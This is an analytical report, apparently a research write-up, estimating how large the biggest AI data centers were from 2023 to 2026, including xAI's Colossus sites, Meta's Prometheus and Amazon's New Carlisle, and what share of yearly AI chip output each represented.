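The size of the whole machine in 2023 is harder to establish. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues place Microsoft's second major cluster for OpenAI in Arizona, where Microsoft completed one building of H100s in 2023, one of H200s in 2024 and two of GB200s in 2025. They estimate 130,000 GPUs in all but don't give a separate count for the first building. Epoch AI lists what is apparently the same campus, in Goodyear, at 58,000 H100e in January 2025, when the first two buildings should have been running.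 If each held half, the first had about 29,000 H100s. Eagle, if it was in Arizona, would then have been half of that building's GPUs but only a ninth of the eventual campus total, so Russinovich was probably thinking of the planned campus rather than what stood there in 2023.

Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in the same year. Pilz and colleagues left these clusters out of their data because Amazon did not specify whether all the chips were on one campus. Meta's two clusters of 24,576 GPUs were also close to this size.

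### Google's TPU pods

Google builds its clusters from pods, which are blocks of TPUs with fast direct connections, and it has joined pods at more than one campus to train a single large model. Google's individual chips were slow in that period, so matching the GPT-4 cluster would have taken about 57,000 TPU v4s, and matching 25,000 H100s would have taken 126,000 of the cheaper TPU v5e chips.

No public figure exists for Google's largest site in 2023, so the estimate here is a guess based on a later figure. Epoch AI puts Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100e on 11 August 2024, the first day of its series of record sites, so Google may have reached this size earlier. The campus then held the equivalent of 17 percent of all the TPU computing power that Epoch AI recorded between November 2022 and June 2024. If Google's largest site had the same share at the end of 2023, it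 held about 35,000 H100e, more than any H100 cluster described above.

Papillion probably hadn't reached its full 80,000 by then. Doing so would have taken 39 percent of all recorded TPU computing power, and Google was also equipping other campuses. Omaha had 65,000 H100e and New Albany, Ohio, had 54,000 by late 2024.

The table compares these sizes with the 1.29 million H100e that Epoch AI recorded for 2023. Each share in the last column applies only if the site had reached the listed size by the end of December.

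| Site or cluster | H100e | Basis for the number | Complete by the end of 2023? | Share of 2023 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Eagle | 14,400 | Benchmark | Yes, as part of a larger machine | 1.1% |
| Amazon | 20,000 | Announcement | Unclear, and perhaps not one site | 1.6% |
| Inflection | 22,000 | Announced plan | Unclear | 1.7% |
| Microsoft, first Arizona H100 building | about 29,000 | Inferred from the campus total in 2025 | Yes | 2.3% |
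| Google's largest site | about 35,000 | Inferred from Papillion in 2024 | Unknown | 2.7% |

### Did the share really fall?

A cluster of 25,000 H100s, near the middle of this list, was 1.9 percent of output in 2023, compared with 2.8 percent for the GPT-4 cluster a year earlier. It had about three times the computing power of the GPT-4 cluster, but quarterly sales grew almost sixfold in the meantime.

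Any builder would have struggled to keep one site at a 2.8 percent share, which would have taken 36,000 H100s by the end of December 2023. Nvidia had sold about 246,000 H100s worldwide by the end of June, so the builder would have needed 15 percent of them, or would have had to install chips very quickly in the autumn. Large buyers were also filling many sites at once. Russinovich said in May 2024 that Microsoft had been adding the equivalent of five Eagles every month. That is 72,000 H100s, more than the Goodyear campus held the following January.

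Part of the fall may come from the data, though. With the gaps in Nvidia's and Google's 2022 sales data filled, the GPT-4 cluster's share is 2.1 percent, close to 1.9. The delay between sale and installation also matters, more in 2023 than in any later year, because 41 percent of that year's computing power was sold in the last three months. Few of those chips can have been running by the end of the year. If installation took one quarter, the share of 25,000 H100s rises to 3.0 percent and the fall disappears.

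### What an unknown site would change

The biggest site of 2023 may not be on any list. Epoch AI's data center database goes back to 2019, but Epoch considers it likely to include the largest sites only from 2024 onward, and starts its trend in August of that year.

The main source for earlier years is the GPU clusters dataset, which began as the data behind the study by Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI has since replaced it with the data center database. The GPU clusters dataset lists more than 500 clusters but covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity as of March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it includes 20 to 37 percent of all H100s made by the end of 2024, 8 to 16 percent of A100s and less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Coverage is best for Meta, at 43 percent of its reported H100s, and much worse for Google, at about 5 percent.

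The dataset may cover the largest clusters better than these percentages suggest. A company that wants attention from investors has a reason to publicize its largest cluster but not its small ones, so the dataset could miss most capacity and still include the largest cluster. But this incentive is weak for Google, which at the time kept its TPUs for its own data centers. Pilz and colleagues also looked for the machines behind the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025 and found a plausible match for only about half. The opening dates in the dataset are also usually a few weeks to a few months late, because the researchers often had to use the date of the first public report. For 2023, dating a cluster three months late could cut its calculated share by a third or more.

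If an undisclosed site had 50,000 H100s at the end of 2023, it would have held 3.9 percent of the year's output, twice the share of a 25,000-chip cluster. A buyer as large as Microsoft could have supplied such a site, which would have needed only about 5 percent of the H100s Nvidia had sold by then.

The largest site at the end of 2023 probably equaled 1 to 4 percent of yearly chip output, and the best single estimate is 2 percent. The low end applies if nothing larger than Eagle was running. The high end applies if there was either an undisclosed site of about 50,000 H100s or the estimated Google site with a one-quarter delay in installation. The range for the GPT-4 cluster is 1.5 to 3.5 percent, which falls within the 2023 range, so the evidence is too weak to show that the share fell between the two years.

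## xAI's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

In September 2024 xAI had 100,000 H100s running in a former appliance factory in Memphis, about four times as many chips as in the clusters companies had announced a year earlier. These were about 2.5 percent of yearly AI chip output, slightly more than the estimated 2 percent for the largest site of 2023. By November 2026 xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, was the largest in the world, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, or 4.5 percent of yearly output. xAI often announces chips long before they run, so the share depends heavily on whether one counts announced or running chips.

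### How xAI built Colossus 1

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when xAI added a road at an old Electrolux building. The site had 25,000 H100e by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after the start. xAI's *Our gigafactory* says construction took 122 days and claims that others had told the company to expect 24 months. xAI had a head start because the factory building already existed.

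The date when the site gained its second 100,000 GPUs is less certain. xAI claims to have doubled the site in 92 days, but Epoch AI dates the doubling to 17 February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000 were in place. Epoch chose that date because it roughly matches what Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had said, and because xAI reported that day that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. xAI may have started its count later, when work on the expansion began. If it instead counted from 2 September, the site reached 200,000 GPUs in early December 2024.

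The first 200,000 GPUs were 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, each counted as one H100e. In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 B200s in GB200 systems. These made up 13 percent of the site's 230,000 chips but raised its computing power by more than a third, to 276,000 H100e. The figures on xAI's own page are less precise about the mix. The page describes a single cluster of 200,000 H100s in one place and of 180,000 in another.

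xAI had more trouble getting electricity than floor space. The first 100,000 chips needed 139 megawatts of IT power, and the first 200,000 needed 278. According to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and their power supply, mobile gas generators began arriving four months before the site started up. In May 2025 xAI was getting 150 megawatts from the grid and had asked the Memphis utility for another 150. The grid could therefore supply only about half of the IT power for 200,000 chips, not counting cooling, and xAI had to generate the rest.

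In September 2025, xAI was replacing the site's air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and a third substation was not yet connected. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's capacity to 209,000 H100e for that period and restored it to 276,000 in November. xAI presumably had the same chips throughout, but for two months it may have lacked the cooling or power to run them all.

### The share of Colossus 1

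The table shows each step as a share of the four-quarter totals worked out earlier. The last column moves the sales window back one quarter, assuming xAI needed that long to install the chips.

| Colossus 1 reached | H100e | Output in the four quarters | Share | Share with a one-quarter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.94 million | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 7.10 million | 2.8% | 3.8% |
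| July 2025 | 276,000 | 11.56 million | 2.4% | 3.1% |

The site's computing power doubled between the first two steps while the four-quarter total grew 1.8-fold, so the share rose only slightly. An error in the dates could easily produce a change of this size. For instance, if xAI had 200,000 GPUs in December 2024, the share was 3.8 percent then, even without a delay. At the third step, the site's computing power rose 38 percent while the four-quarter total rose 63 percent, so the share fell.

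The one-quarter delay is probably more accurate for the first step. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100s on the second day of the quarter's last month, so those chips cannot include any that Nvidia sold in the following four weeks.

People often compare a site like this with Nvidia's sales alone, which gives a higher share. Nvidia sold 3.32 million H100e in 2024, so the first 100,000 chips equaled 3.0 percent of that total. They were 3.7 percent of the roughly 2.7 million H100s and H200s Nvidia sold, a count that excludes Blackwell, the slower chips for China and older models. Both percentages use sales for the full calendar year, including about four months after the site reached that size.

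When a company buys its chips quickly, its share of the supply at the time is also larger than a yearly figure suggests. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 790,000 H100s, not counting the H20. If xAI had bought all its first chips in one quarter of that size, it would have taken about an eighth of Nvidia's sales.

The first 100,000 chips may not have worked as one cluster. Lockwood describes four halls of 25,000 GPUs each and mentions rumors that xAI had not designed them to run as a single system. By February 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, which would have needed several halls at once. That July, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, Musk described all 230,000 GPUs as one "supercluster" for training Grok, xAI's language model, and said that cloud companies handled inference.

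In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described Colossus 1 as the largest fully operational single cluster, excluding Google's linked campuses. By then, Epoch AI had ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site above it for three months. The two rankings can both be right because the first compares clusters and the second compares sites.

### Colossus 2 in four steps

xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the site through satellite and drone images and through the filing that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, made before selling shares to the public. The filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of power, a second of 110,000 GB300s (Nvidia's name for B300 chips in large systems) with 220 megawatts, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s.

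Epoch AI matched these phases to the equipment visible at the site. In September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 megawatts. By 19 October a battery facility looked complete and the gas turbines looked connected, so Epoch concluded that the first cluster was running. That cluster had 278,000 H100e, almost the same as Colossus 1, but used less than half as many chips and 30 percent less IT power.

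| Colossus 2 reached | H100e | IT power (megawatts) | Output in the four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 | 239 | 13.3 million | 2.1% |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | 490 | about 21 million | 2.6% |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | about 21 million | 5.3% |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | about 33 million | 4.5% |

The 2026 output figures extend the earlier extrapolations to December. Extrapolating from the last quarter of 2025 instead of the full year would lower the final figure to about 30 million H100e and raise the November share to 4.9 percent.

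New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta were both larger than Colossus 2 in October 2025, and New Carlisle was still larger in April 2026. Colossus 2 became the largest site only with the third step, which doubled the site in about ten weeks. Epoch AI expects no site to clearly exceed it before the second half of 2027.

The share at the third step depends on which quarter the step falls in. In its June data, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.1 million H100e on 1 July, but it later moved the date to 15 June. That puts the step in an earlier quarter, when yearly output was about 21 million H100e rather than 26 million, and raises the share from 4.3 percent to 5.3. The share at the second step is also sensitive to timing. Epoch dates that step to 6 April, the date of an image, but if the chips were already running in late March, the share was 3.3 percent rather than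 2.6.

The evidence for the third step is also weaker than for the first two. When SpaceX made its filing, the 220,000 chips were the "next phase of expansion". Epoch AI estimated that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough generation for about 900, and concluded that xAI had finished the expansion on time. These capacity estimates show that xAI could have run the chips by mid-June, which is strong evidence for the expansion but not a count of the chips installed.

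### What was running in November 2026

Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center in a report of 6 November 2026, listed in its *AI data centers*, and estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent as much computing power. On the same day, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked Colossus 2 second, with 946 megawatts against 1,037 at New Carlisle. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100e. This put it first in both power capacity and computing power, with about 45 percent more computing power than the runner-up, Stargate Abilene.

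The November total corresponds to about 583,000 Blackwell GPUs at 2.53 H100e per chip, the rate Epoch AI uses here for both the GB200 and the GB300. The site had more computing power than all the AI chips sold in the second quarter of 2024, which totaled 1.12 million H100e.

Epoch AI gives an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for record sites, so the true size is probably between 1.13 million and 1.92 million H100e, and the share between 3.4 and 5.8 percent. The date is also uncertain, because Epoch revised its figure in November but xAI may have reached that size earlier. If it did so by the end of September, the share was 5.7 percent.

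In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI had forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the late-November estimate is only 5 percent higher. In August, Epoch expected no further increase until xAI finished a third building around February 2027, which would bring the site to 1,824,000 H100e, but about half of that increase had arrived by late November.

### Announced size and operating size

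The forecast of 1.4 million H100e is equivalent to 550,000 Blackwell chips, the number Musk announced in the summer of 2025. TweakTown reported then that the chips, a mix of GB200s and GB300s, were "coming soon" to Colossus 2. A fifth of them were running by October 2025. Musk first reported that all 550,000 were in place on 25 September 2026, about fourteen months after the announcement.

The announcement gave the correct number of chips, equal to 1.39 million H100e, but they were not in place until the third quarter of 2026. By then yearly output had grown to about 26 million H100e, so the chips made up 5.3 percent of it. Treating the announcement as the site's size in the third quarter of 2025 would have given a share of 12 percent, because 11.56 million H100e were sold in the year to that September. In a market that grows 2.5-fold a year, comparing next year's site with this year's output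 more than doubles the share.

Early in 2026 Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch estimates that the chips running in mid-January accounted for 239 megawatts of IT power. Part of the gap could come from definitions, because IT power excludes cooling. For a site like this one, Epoch usually multiplies IT power by 1.4 to get the total, which would be about 335 megawatts in January. By the same rule, the total passed one gigawatt sometime between April and June.

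Musk's latest target is more than twice the size Epoch AI estimates. *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍* (Bu, 2026), published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports the schedule he gave in September for 660,000 more GB300s. The first batch of 220,000 was to start running within a week, the second in November, and the third by the end of December if things went well. The three batches would bring Colossus 2 to about 1.21 million chips. Adding the 230,000 at Colossus 1 gives the 1.44 million in the headline of *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026).

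On that schedule, the site would have had 770,000 chips in early October and 990,000 sometime in November. Epoch AI's late-November estimate is equivalent to 583,000 chips. Even the top of Epoch's likely range, about 760,000, is slightly below the 770,000 due in early October.

xAI may simply be late. But Epoch's estimates can also lag behind the site. On 6 November it was still using a figure equivalent to 440,000 chips, six weeks after Musk had counted 550,000. Another possibility is that they are counting different buildings. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that xAI plans to add two data centers with those names to Colossus 2 by the end of the year, both in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. Epoch AI's August notes on the site describe three buildings and mention neither name. Whether the new ones belong to the same site will depend on how far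 away they are.

Electricity provides a rough check on the target. At about 2.1 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, 1.21 million chips need about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, twice what Epoch AI saw in late November. Colossus 2 has relied on gas turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* describes dozens of temporary turbines and disputes over their permits and pollution. Morales reports that xAI is also building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant.

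On 29 November Musk wrote that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, would add almost a gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that the utility has given no size or date, and that its last documented approval was for a little over 100 megawatts. Once finished, the power plant and the grid connection would together add about 2.2 gigawatts, more than the roughly 1.8 gigawatts that the missing chips and their cooling would need. xAI seems unlikely to have both by the end of December.

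If xAI did reach 1.21 million chips that month, Colossus 2 would have 3.06 million H100e, or 9 percent of 2026 output. The estimate of what was running in late November is half that.

### Owner and user

xAI built both sites to train and run its own models, but by the middle of 2026 it was renting much of their capacity to competitors. In May Anthropic agreed to take all the computing power at Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic began using the site by 1 June. The chips had been 2.4 percent of yearly output when xAI completed them the previous summer. By the time the tenant moved in, yearly output had nearly doubled and they were worth 1.3 percent.

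Discussing the reasons for the deal, Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Adding up all of xAI's chips in Memphis would therefore overstate how many the company could use for one job. In late November the two sites together had about 1.75 million H100e, or 5.3 percent of yearly output, but Epoch AI counts them separately.

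Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (*Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026), the May 2026 agreement covers both sites, and SpaceX presented it to investors as a way to earn money from idle capacity. Epoch AI lists xAI, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, as users of Colossus 2, but does not give each company's share of the chips.

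*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told investors. In June SpaceX disclosed payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion a month. In October Anthropic disclosed two agreements that would cost it about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. Anthropic already had all of Colossus 1 in June, so unless the price rose sharply, most of the increase must pay for chips elsewhere, most likely in Colossus 2. That could be several hundred thousand H100e, but the payments alone aren't enough to determine the number.

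xAI has other customers whose chips are harder to place. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes a similar deal with Google, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, reports that the AI developer Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029. By November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

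Colossus 2's 4.5 percent share of yearly AI chip output is therefore the most any one developer could use there. If Anthropic rented half the site, for example, Anthropic and xAI could each have used at most about 2.2 percent, about the same share as the site's first cluster in October 2025.

A site's tenants can also change much faster than its buildings. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, either side can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, and both could end by the following May. Databases that record only the current user can mislead readers about earlier years. For example, Epoch AI's list of record sites shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, when xAI was preparing to train Grok there and Anthropic's lease was twenty months away.

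## Meta's 100,000-GPU clusters and Prometheus

In October 2024 Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, almost certainly the one it later said had 129,000. That many chips equaled 2.4 to 3.3 percent of yearly AI chip output, depending on when Meta finished installing them. The cluster was probably larger than Colossus 1 for a few months, but Meta has not published the cluster's location, and Epoch AI leaves it off its list of record sites. Prometheus, Meta's largest site in 2026, had the equivalent of about 770,000 H100s by the end of November, or 2.3 percent of yearly output. Epoch AI's June data listed Prometheus as the world's largest site at two different times, but its later figures support neither record.

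### One cluster per building

In March 2024, Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each (Meta, 2024). The largest AI machine it had previously described had 16,000 A100s, or about 5,000 H100e. One new cluster used InfiniBand, a network technology from supercomputing, and the other used a form of Ethernet, so that Meta could compare the two at scale. At first, large clusters reached only 10 to 90 percent of the expected network speed in tests, while small ones exceeded 90 percent. Meta brought the large ones to the same level by changing how it assigned jobs to machines and routed their traffic.

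In a history of its data centers, Meta (2025) says it built both clusters in late 2023 and sized each to use all the power in one building, typically a few tens of megawatts. A cluster of 24,576 H100s needs 34 megawatts at 1.39 kilowatts of IT power per chip, the figure Epoch AI uses for Colossus 1.

Each cluster equaled 1.9 percent of 2023 output. Meta usually puts five or more identical buildings on one campus, so the two clusters may have been on the same site. If so, that site had 49,152 H100s, or 3.8 percent of the year's output, near the top of the range estimated earlier for the largest site of 2023.

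### Five emptied data centers

Meta needed the power of a whole campus for its next cluster, so it emptied five working data centers and filled them with 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months", as Meta puts it. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president, said in a talk reported by Converge Digest that the company moved the services running there to other sites, dug trenches for new fiber between the buildings, quadrupled the network capacity and designed robots to move the racks.

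Each of the five buildings held about 25,800 chips, only slightly more than one of Meta's 2023 clusters, so the new cluster was in effect five of the earlier ones joined together.

Connecting chips in different buildings was difficult because distance slows communication. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network and software that Meta developed for Llama 4. A message between chips in different buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, mainly because it passed through more switches and longer cables. The chips could also send 2.8 times as much data as the links between buildings could carry. Meta's new software shortened each training step by up to 12 percent and made jobs on about 96,000 GPUs start as much as 11 times faster.

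That start-up test is good evidence that Meta could run one job across several buildings, but it doesn't show how many chips the main Llama 4 run used. No comparable evidence exists for the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1.

### When and where it ran

The best evidence for the cluster's date is the transcript of Meta's October 2024 earnings call (Meta, 2024). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company was training Llama 4 on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s" and bigger than any he had seen reported. xAI had reached 100,000 GPUs at the start of September. A year later, Meta gave the figure of 129,000 but did not say when it had installed the last chip.

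Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* dates the 100,000-GPU cluster to 2023, but Meta probably didn't have enough chips then. The Next Platform calculated in 2024 that Meta's H100 purchases for 2023 and 2024 would fill twenty clusters of 24,576 GPUs. It assigned 350,000 of those chips to 2024, which leaves about 140,000 for 2023. Meta's two 24,576-GPU clusters used about 49,000 of those, leaving fewer than 100,000.

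If Meta had all 129,000 chips running by the end of September 2024, they equaled 3.3 percent of yearly output. If it finished in the last quarter of the year, they equaled 2.4 percent. Allowing one quarter for installation raises these shares to 4.3 and 3.3 percent.

The cluster counts as one site under Epoch AI's definition because its buildings were adjacent and had one owner. It would have been the largest known site until xAI doubled Colossus 1, sometime between December 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI's record series goes directly from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e at Colossus 1, so it is probably missing a site 29 percent larger than its late-2024 record holder.

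Epoch AI originally placed the 129,000 H100s in New Albany, Ohio, where Prometheus now stands. In April 2026 it removed the campus's five older buildings from its estimate for Prometheus, after an industry expert familiar with the project said these were not the buildings Meta had filled with H100s. Meta's electricity data, which Measured AI reproduces, fit the expert's account. The whole campus used 521,217 megawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 59 megawatts. At full power, the H100s would have used that much electricity in four months. If the cluster had started in the autumn, its consumption could just about fit within the 2024 total, but it would have left little electricity for anything else on the campus that year.

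### From ordinary campus to Prometheus

Meta broke ground in New Albany in 2017 on an ordinary data center for its apps. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* says the first five buildings took two to three years each. According to an early Epoch AI account that GlobeSt reported, Meta turned the campus toward advanced AI in early 2025, which would raise the site's power from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026.

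To add capacity, Meta took space in data centers that other companies, such as QTS and Vantage, were building nearby, and at the same time put up its own tents of waterproof fabric over aluminum frames. The tents use prefabricated power and cooling units and have no backup diesel generators, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026), so Meta gave up some reliability to save time. Cleanview estimates that the tents halved construction time.

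Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* shows that tents saved Meta time, but a lack of power then delayed the northern group. Meta began clearing land for that group around June 2025, and one tent had a roof by mid-October. By the end of August 2026 all twelve tents looked complete, but none was running.

Most of the tents depend on two gas power plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, which the pipeline company Williams is building to supply 200 megawatts each. Measured AI reports that the southern plant has 30 turbines and engines and no connection to the grid. For other parts of the campus, Meta can draw up to 250 megawatts from a substation that the local utility built for an Intel chip factory. Intel has delayed the factory's opening to 2031.

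An infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 showed hot roof vents on four of the six tents beside the southern plant, and about 69 percent of the plant's capacity was running. Epoch AI therefore counted four tents as operational.

Each tent adds about 26 megawatts of IT power and 29,000 H100e. That is more computing power than either of the clusters that each filled a whole building in 2023, when they were among the largest in the world. By late 2026, a tent's computing power was 0.1 percent of yearly AI chip output.

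### Two records that disappeared

Epoch AI's estimates of the site changed greatly between June and October 2026. The table compares the two versions.

| Date | H100e, June data | Share | H100e, October data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 92,000 | 0.7% | 87,000 | 0.7% |
| January 2026 | 410,000 | 2.4% | 419,000 | 2.5% |
| Late February 2026 | 490,000 | 2.9% | 419,000 | 2.5% |
| Late May 2026 | 760,000 | 3.6% | 419,000 | 2.0% |
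| Late August 2026 | 840,000 (projected) | 3.2% | 536,000 | 2.1% |
| End of November 2026 | 1,000,000 (projected for October) | 3.0% | 770,000 (projected) | 2.3% |

In the June data, Prometheus became the world's largest site on 27 February and again on 28 May. In the October data, it had 419,000 H100e on both dates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives Amazon's Indiana site more on both dates, with 471,000 in February and 686,000 in May. The February record was doubtful even in the June data, because Prometheus led by only 4 percent and Epoch's estimates can be off by a factor of 1.3.

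The May record disappeared because the tents had no power. They looked structurally complete in a satellite image from 18 May, but crews were still working around them and on the power plant next door. Counting buildings as operational once they looked finished would have nearly doubled the site's share that month.

The latest figure could have the same weakness. Epoch AI ranked Prometheus fourth in the world in late November, with 770,000 H100e and 676 megawatts of IT power. That figure was a projection from early October, based on planning documents that scheduled the gas plants for dates from the third quarter to late 2026. In September the northern plant had all its turbines but was not running. If neither plant had added power since August, the site still had 536,000 H100e, or 1.6 percent of yearly output.

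In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in May 2026. It now expects that to happen around April 2027. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so the November 2026 estimate corresponds to roughly 880 megawatts of total power.

### Five buildings that may be missing

Epoch AI may have been wrong to leave out the five older buildings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes 83,000 GB200 GPUs that Meta installed in five of its traditional buildings, each with about 30 megawatts. The paper calls this cluster part of a larger one-gigawatt buildout but doesn't name the site.

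New Albany, which has five traditional buildings, fits the description. Meta describes Prometheus as a one-gigawatt cluster that includes several such buildings as well as tents. The expert told Epoch AI that the New Albany buildings didn't hold the 129,000 H100s, but that doesn't rule out GB200s. Measured AI also puts the AI capacity installed at the campus, apparently around May 2026, at more than 500 megawatts. Adding 150 megawatts for the five buildings to Epoch's revised figure for that month gives 518 megawatts, though Measured AI may have used one of Epoch's older estimates.

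The five buildings seem more likely than not to be in New Albany, but part of the one-gigawatt buildout could be on another campus, because Meta is extending its software to train models across distant data centers. Meta could settle the question by naming the site.

These chips would add about 210,000 H100e. If they were running by January 2026, Prometheus had about 629,000 H100e that month, or 3.7 percent of yearly output, and was the world's largest site until New Carlisle expanded in March. At the end of November, Prometheus would have had 980,000 H100e, or 3.0 percent, and about 1.07 gigawatts of total power.

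Traditional Meta buildings have no liquid cooling, which the GB200 requires, so Meta placed four cooling racks beside every two racks of GPUs to transfer heat from the liquid to the air in the room. The converted buildings also provide a check on Epoch AI's method. At Epoch's usual 2.09 kilowatts per chip, 150 megawatts would support about 72,000 GPUs, but Ardestani and colleagues report 83,000, or 16 percent more. Meta fitted the extra chips within the same power supply by planning to limit each one to about 80 percent of its 1,200-watt rating, which slowed each chip but increased the total work the cluster could do.

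A power-based estimate could therefore miss a seventh of the chips at such a site. The effect on computing power is smaller, because H100e assumes that every chip runs at its full rated speed.

### A minority of Meta's own chips

Meta's largest cluster contained less than half of the company's chips. In March 2024, Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, as part of a fleet with computing power equal to nearly 600,000 H100s. Under that plan, the 129,000-chip cluster would hold 37 percent of Meta's H100s and 22 percent of its computing power, and each of the two clusters from 2023 would hold 7 percent of the H100s.

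If Meta had put all 350,000 H100s in one place, the site's chips would have equaled 6.6 percent of 2024 output, more than at any site examined so far. The site would have needed about 490 megawatts, more than three campuses, each with five 30-megawatt buildings, could supply. The share of output at a Meta site therefore depended on how much power the company could bring to one location as well as on how many chips it could buy.

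Meta also uses its chips to recommend content and choose ads. Its first AI clusters, with about 4,000 GPUs each, trained the systems that rank posts and recommend videos. Epoch AI notes that Meta still uses large amounts of computing power for these tasks but has published no breakdown. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents the New Albany campus as the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse language models, while Measured AI reports that the campus also runs recommendation and ad systems.

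Meta's GPU fleet exceeded 600,000 H100e by August 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Meta Highlights 600K GPUs, Custom Chips, Next-Gen Fabrics*. Meta has since spread new chips over many sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 147,000 H100e at Meta's Aiken site and 134,000 at its Los Lunas site in the autumn of 2026. The June data had four more sites, in Temple, Jeffersonville, Rosemount and Kuna, reaching a combined 780,000 H100e by the end of September.

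Together these six sites have about 1.06 million H100e. Prometheus has 770,000, or about 42 percent of the computing power at all seven sites. Its share of Meta's total is smaller, because that total also includes the older H100 cluster and capacity rented from cloud companies.

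## Anthropic and Amazon's Trainium site at New Carlisle

At the end of 2025, the largest known AI site was a group of Amazon data centers in New Carlisle, Indiana. It had about 471,000 H100e, or 3.5 percent of that year's AI chip output. The site used only Amazon's Trainium2 chips and probably held about half of those in existence. In early November 2026, New Carlisle still had more IT power than any other site but ranked third in computing power.

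### Sixteen chips to a server, a thousand UltraServers to a building

Amazon built the New Carlisle site for Anthropic as the main site of Project Rainier, which it announced in late 2024. Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design subsidiary, designed the Trainium2 chip and the system around it. Amazon designed its own chip partly because Nvidia's GPUs were expensive (Fortune, 2025).

A Trainium2 has two thirds of an H100's rated speed, so a large training run needs a great many of them and fast links between them. Amazon describes two networks. Each server holds 16 chips, and direct connections called NeuronLinks join four servers into an "UltraServer" of 64 chips. A second, slower network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter, joins the UltraServers inside a building and from one data center to another. Half a million chips would fill about 7,800 UltraServers. (Amazon writes of "tens of thousands" of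 UltraServers, which fits the number of individual servers better.)

The second network runs between buildings, so New Carlisle could in principle work as one cluster. Amazon calls Project Rainier a cluster but hasn't published how many chips have been used for a single job. Anthropic also uses the chips to run its language model, Claude, for customers.

Epoch AI tracks the site building by building. Each of the first 16 buildings has about 57 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 64,000 chips, or 1,000 UltraServers.

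| New Carlisle reached | Buildings | H100e | IT power (megawatts) | Output in the four quarters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 300,000 | 398 | 9.0 million | 3.3% |
| December 2025 | 11 | 471,000 | 626 | 13.3 million | 3.5% |
| March 2026 | 16 | 686,000 | 910 | about 17 million | 4.0% |
| October 2026 | 18 | 818,000 | 1,037 | about 33 million | 2.5% |

The share fell at the last step because the site grew by only 19 percent after March, while yearly output nearly doubled.

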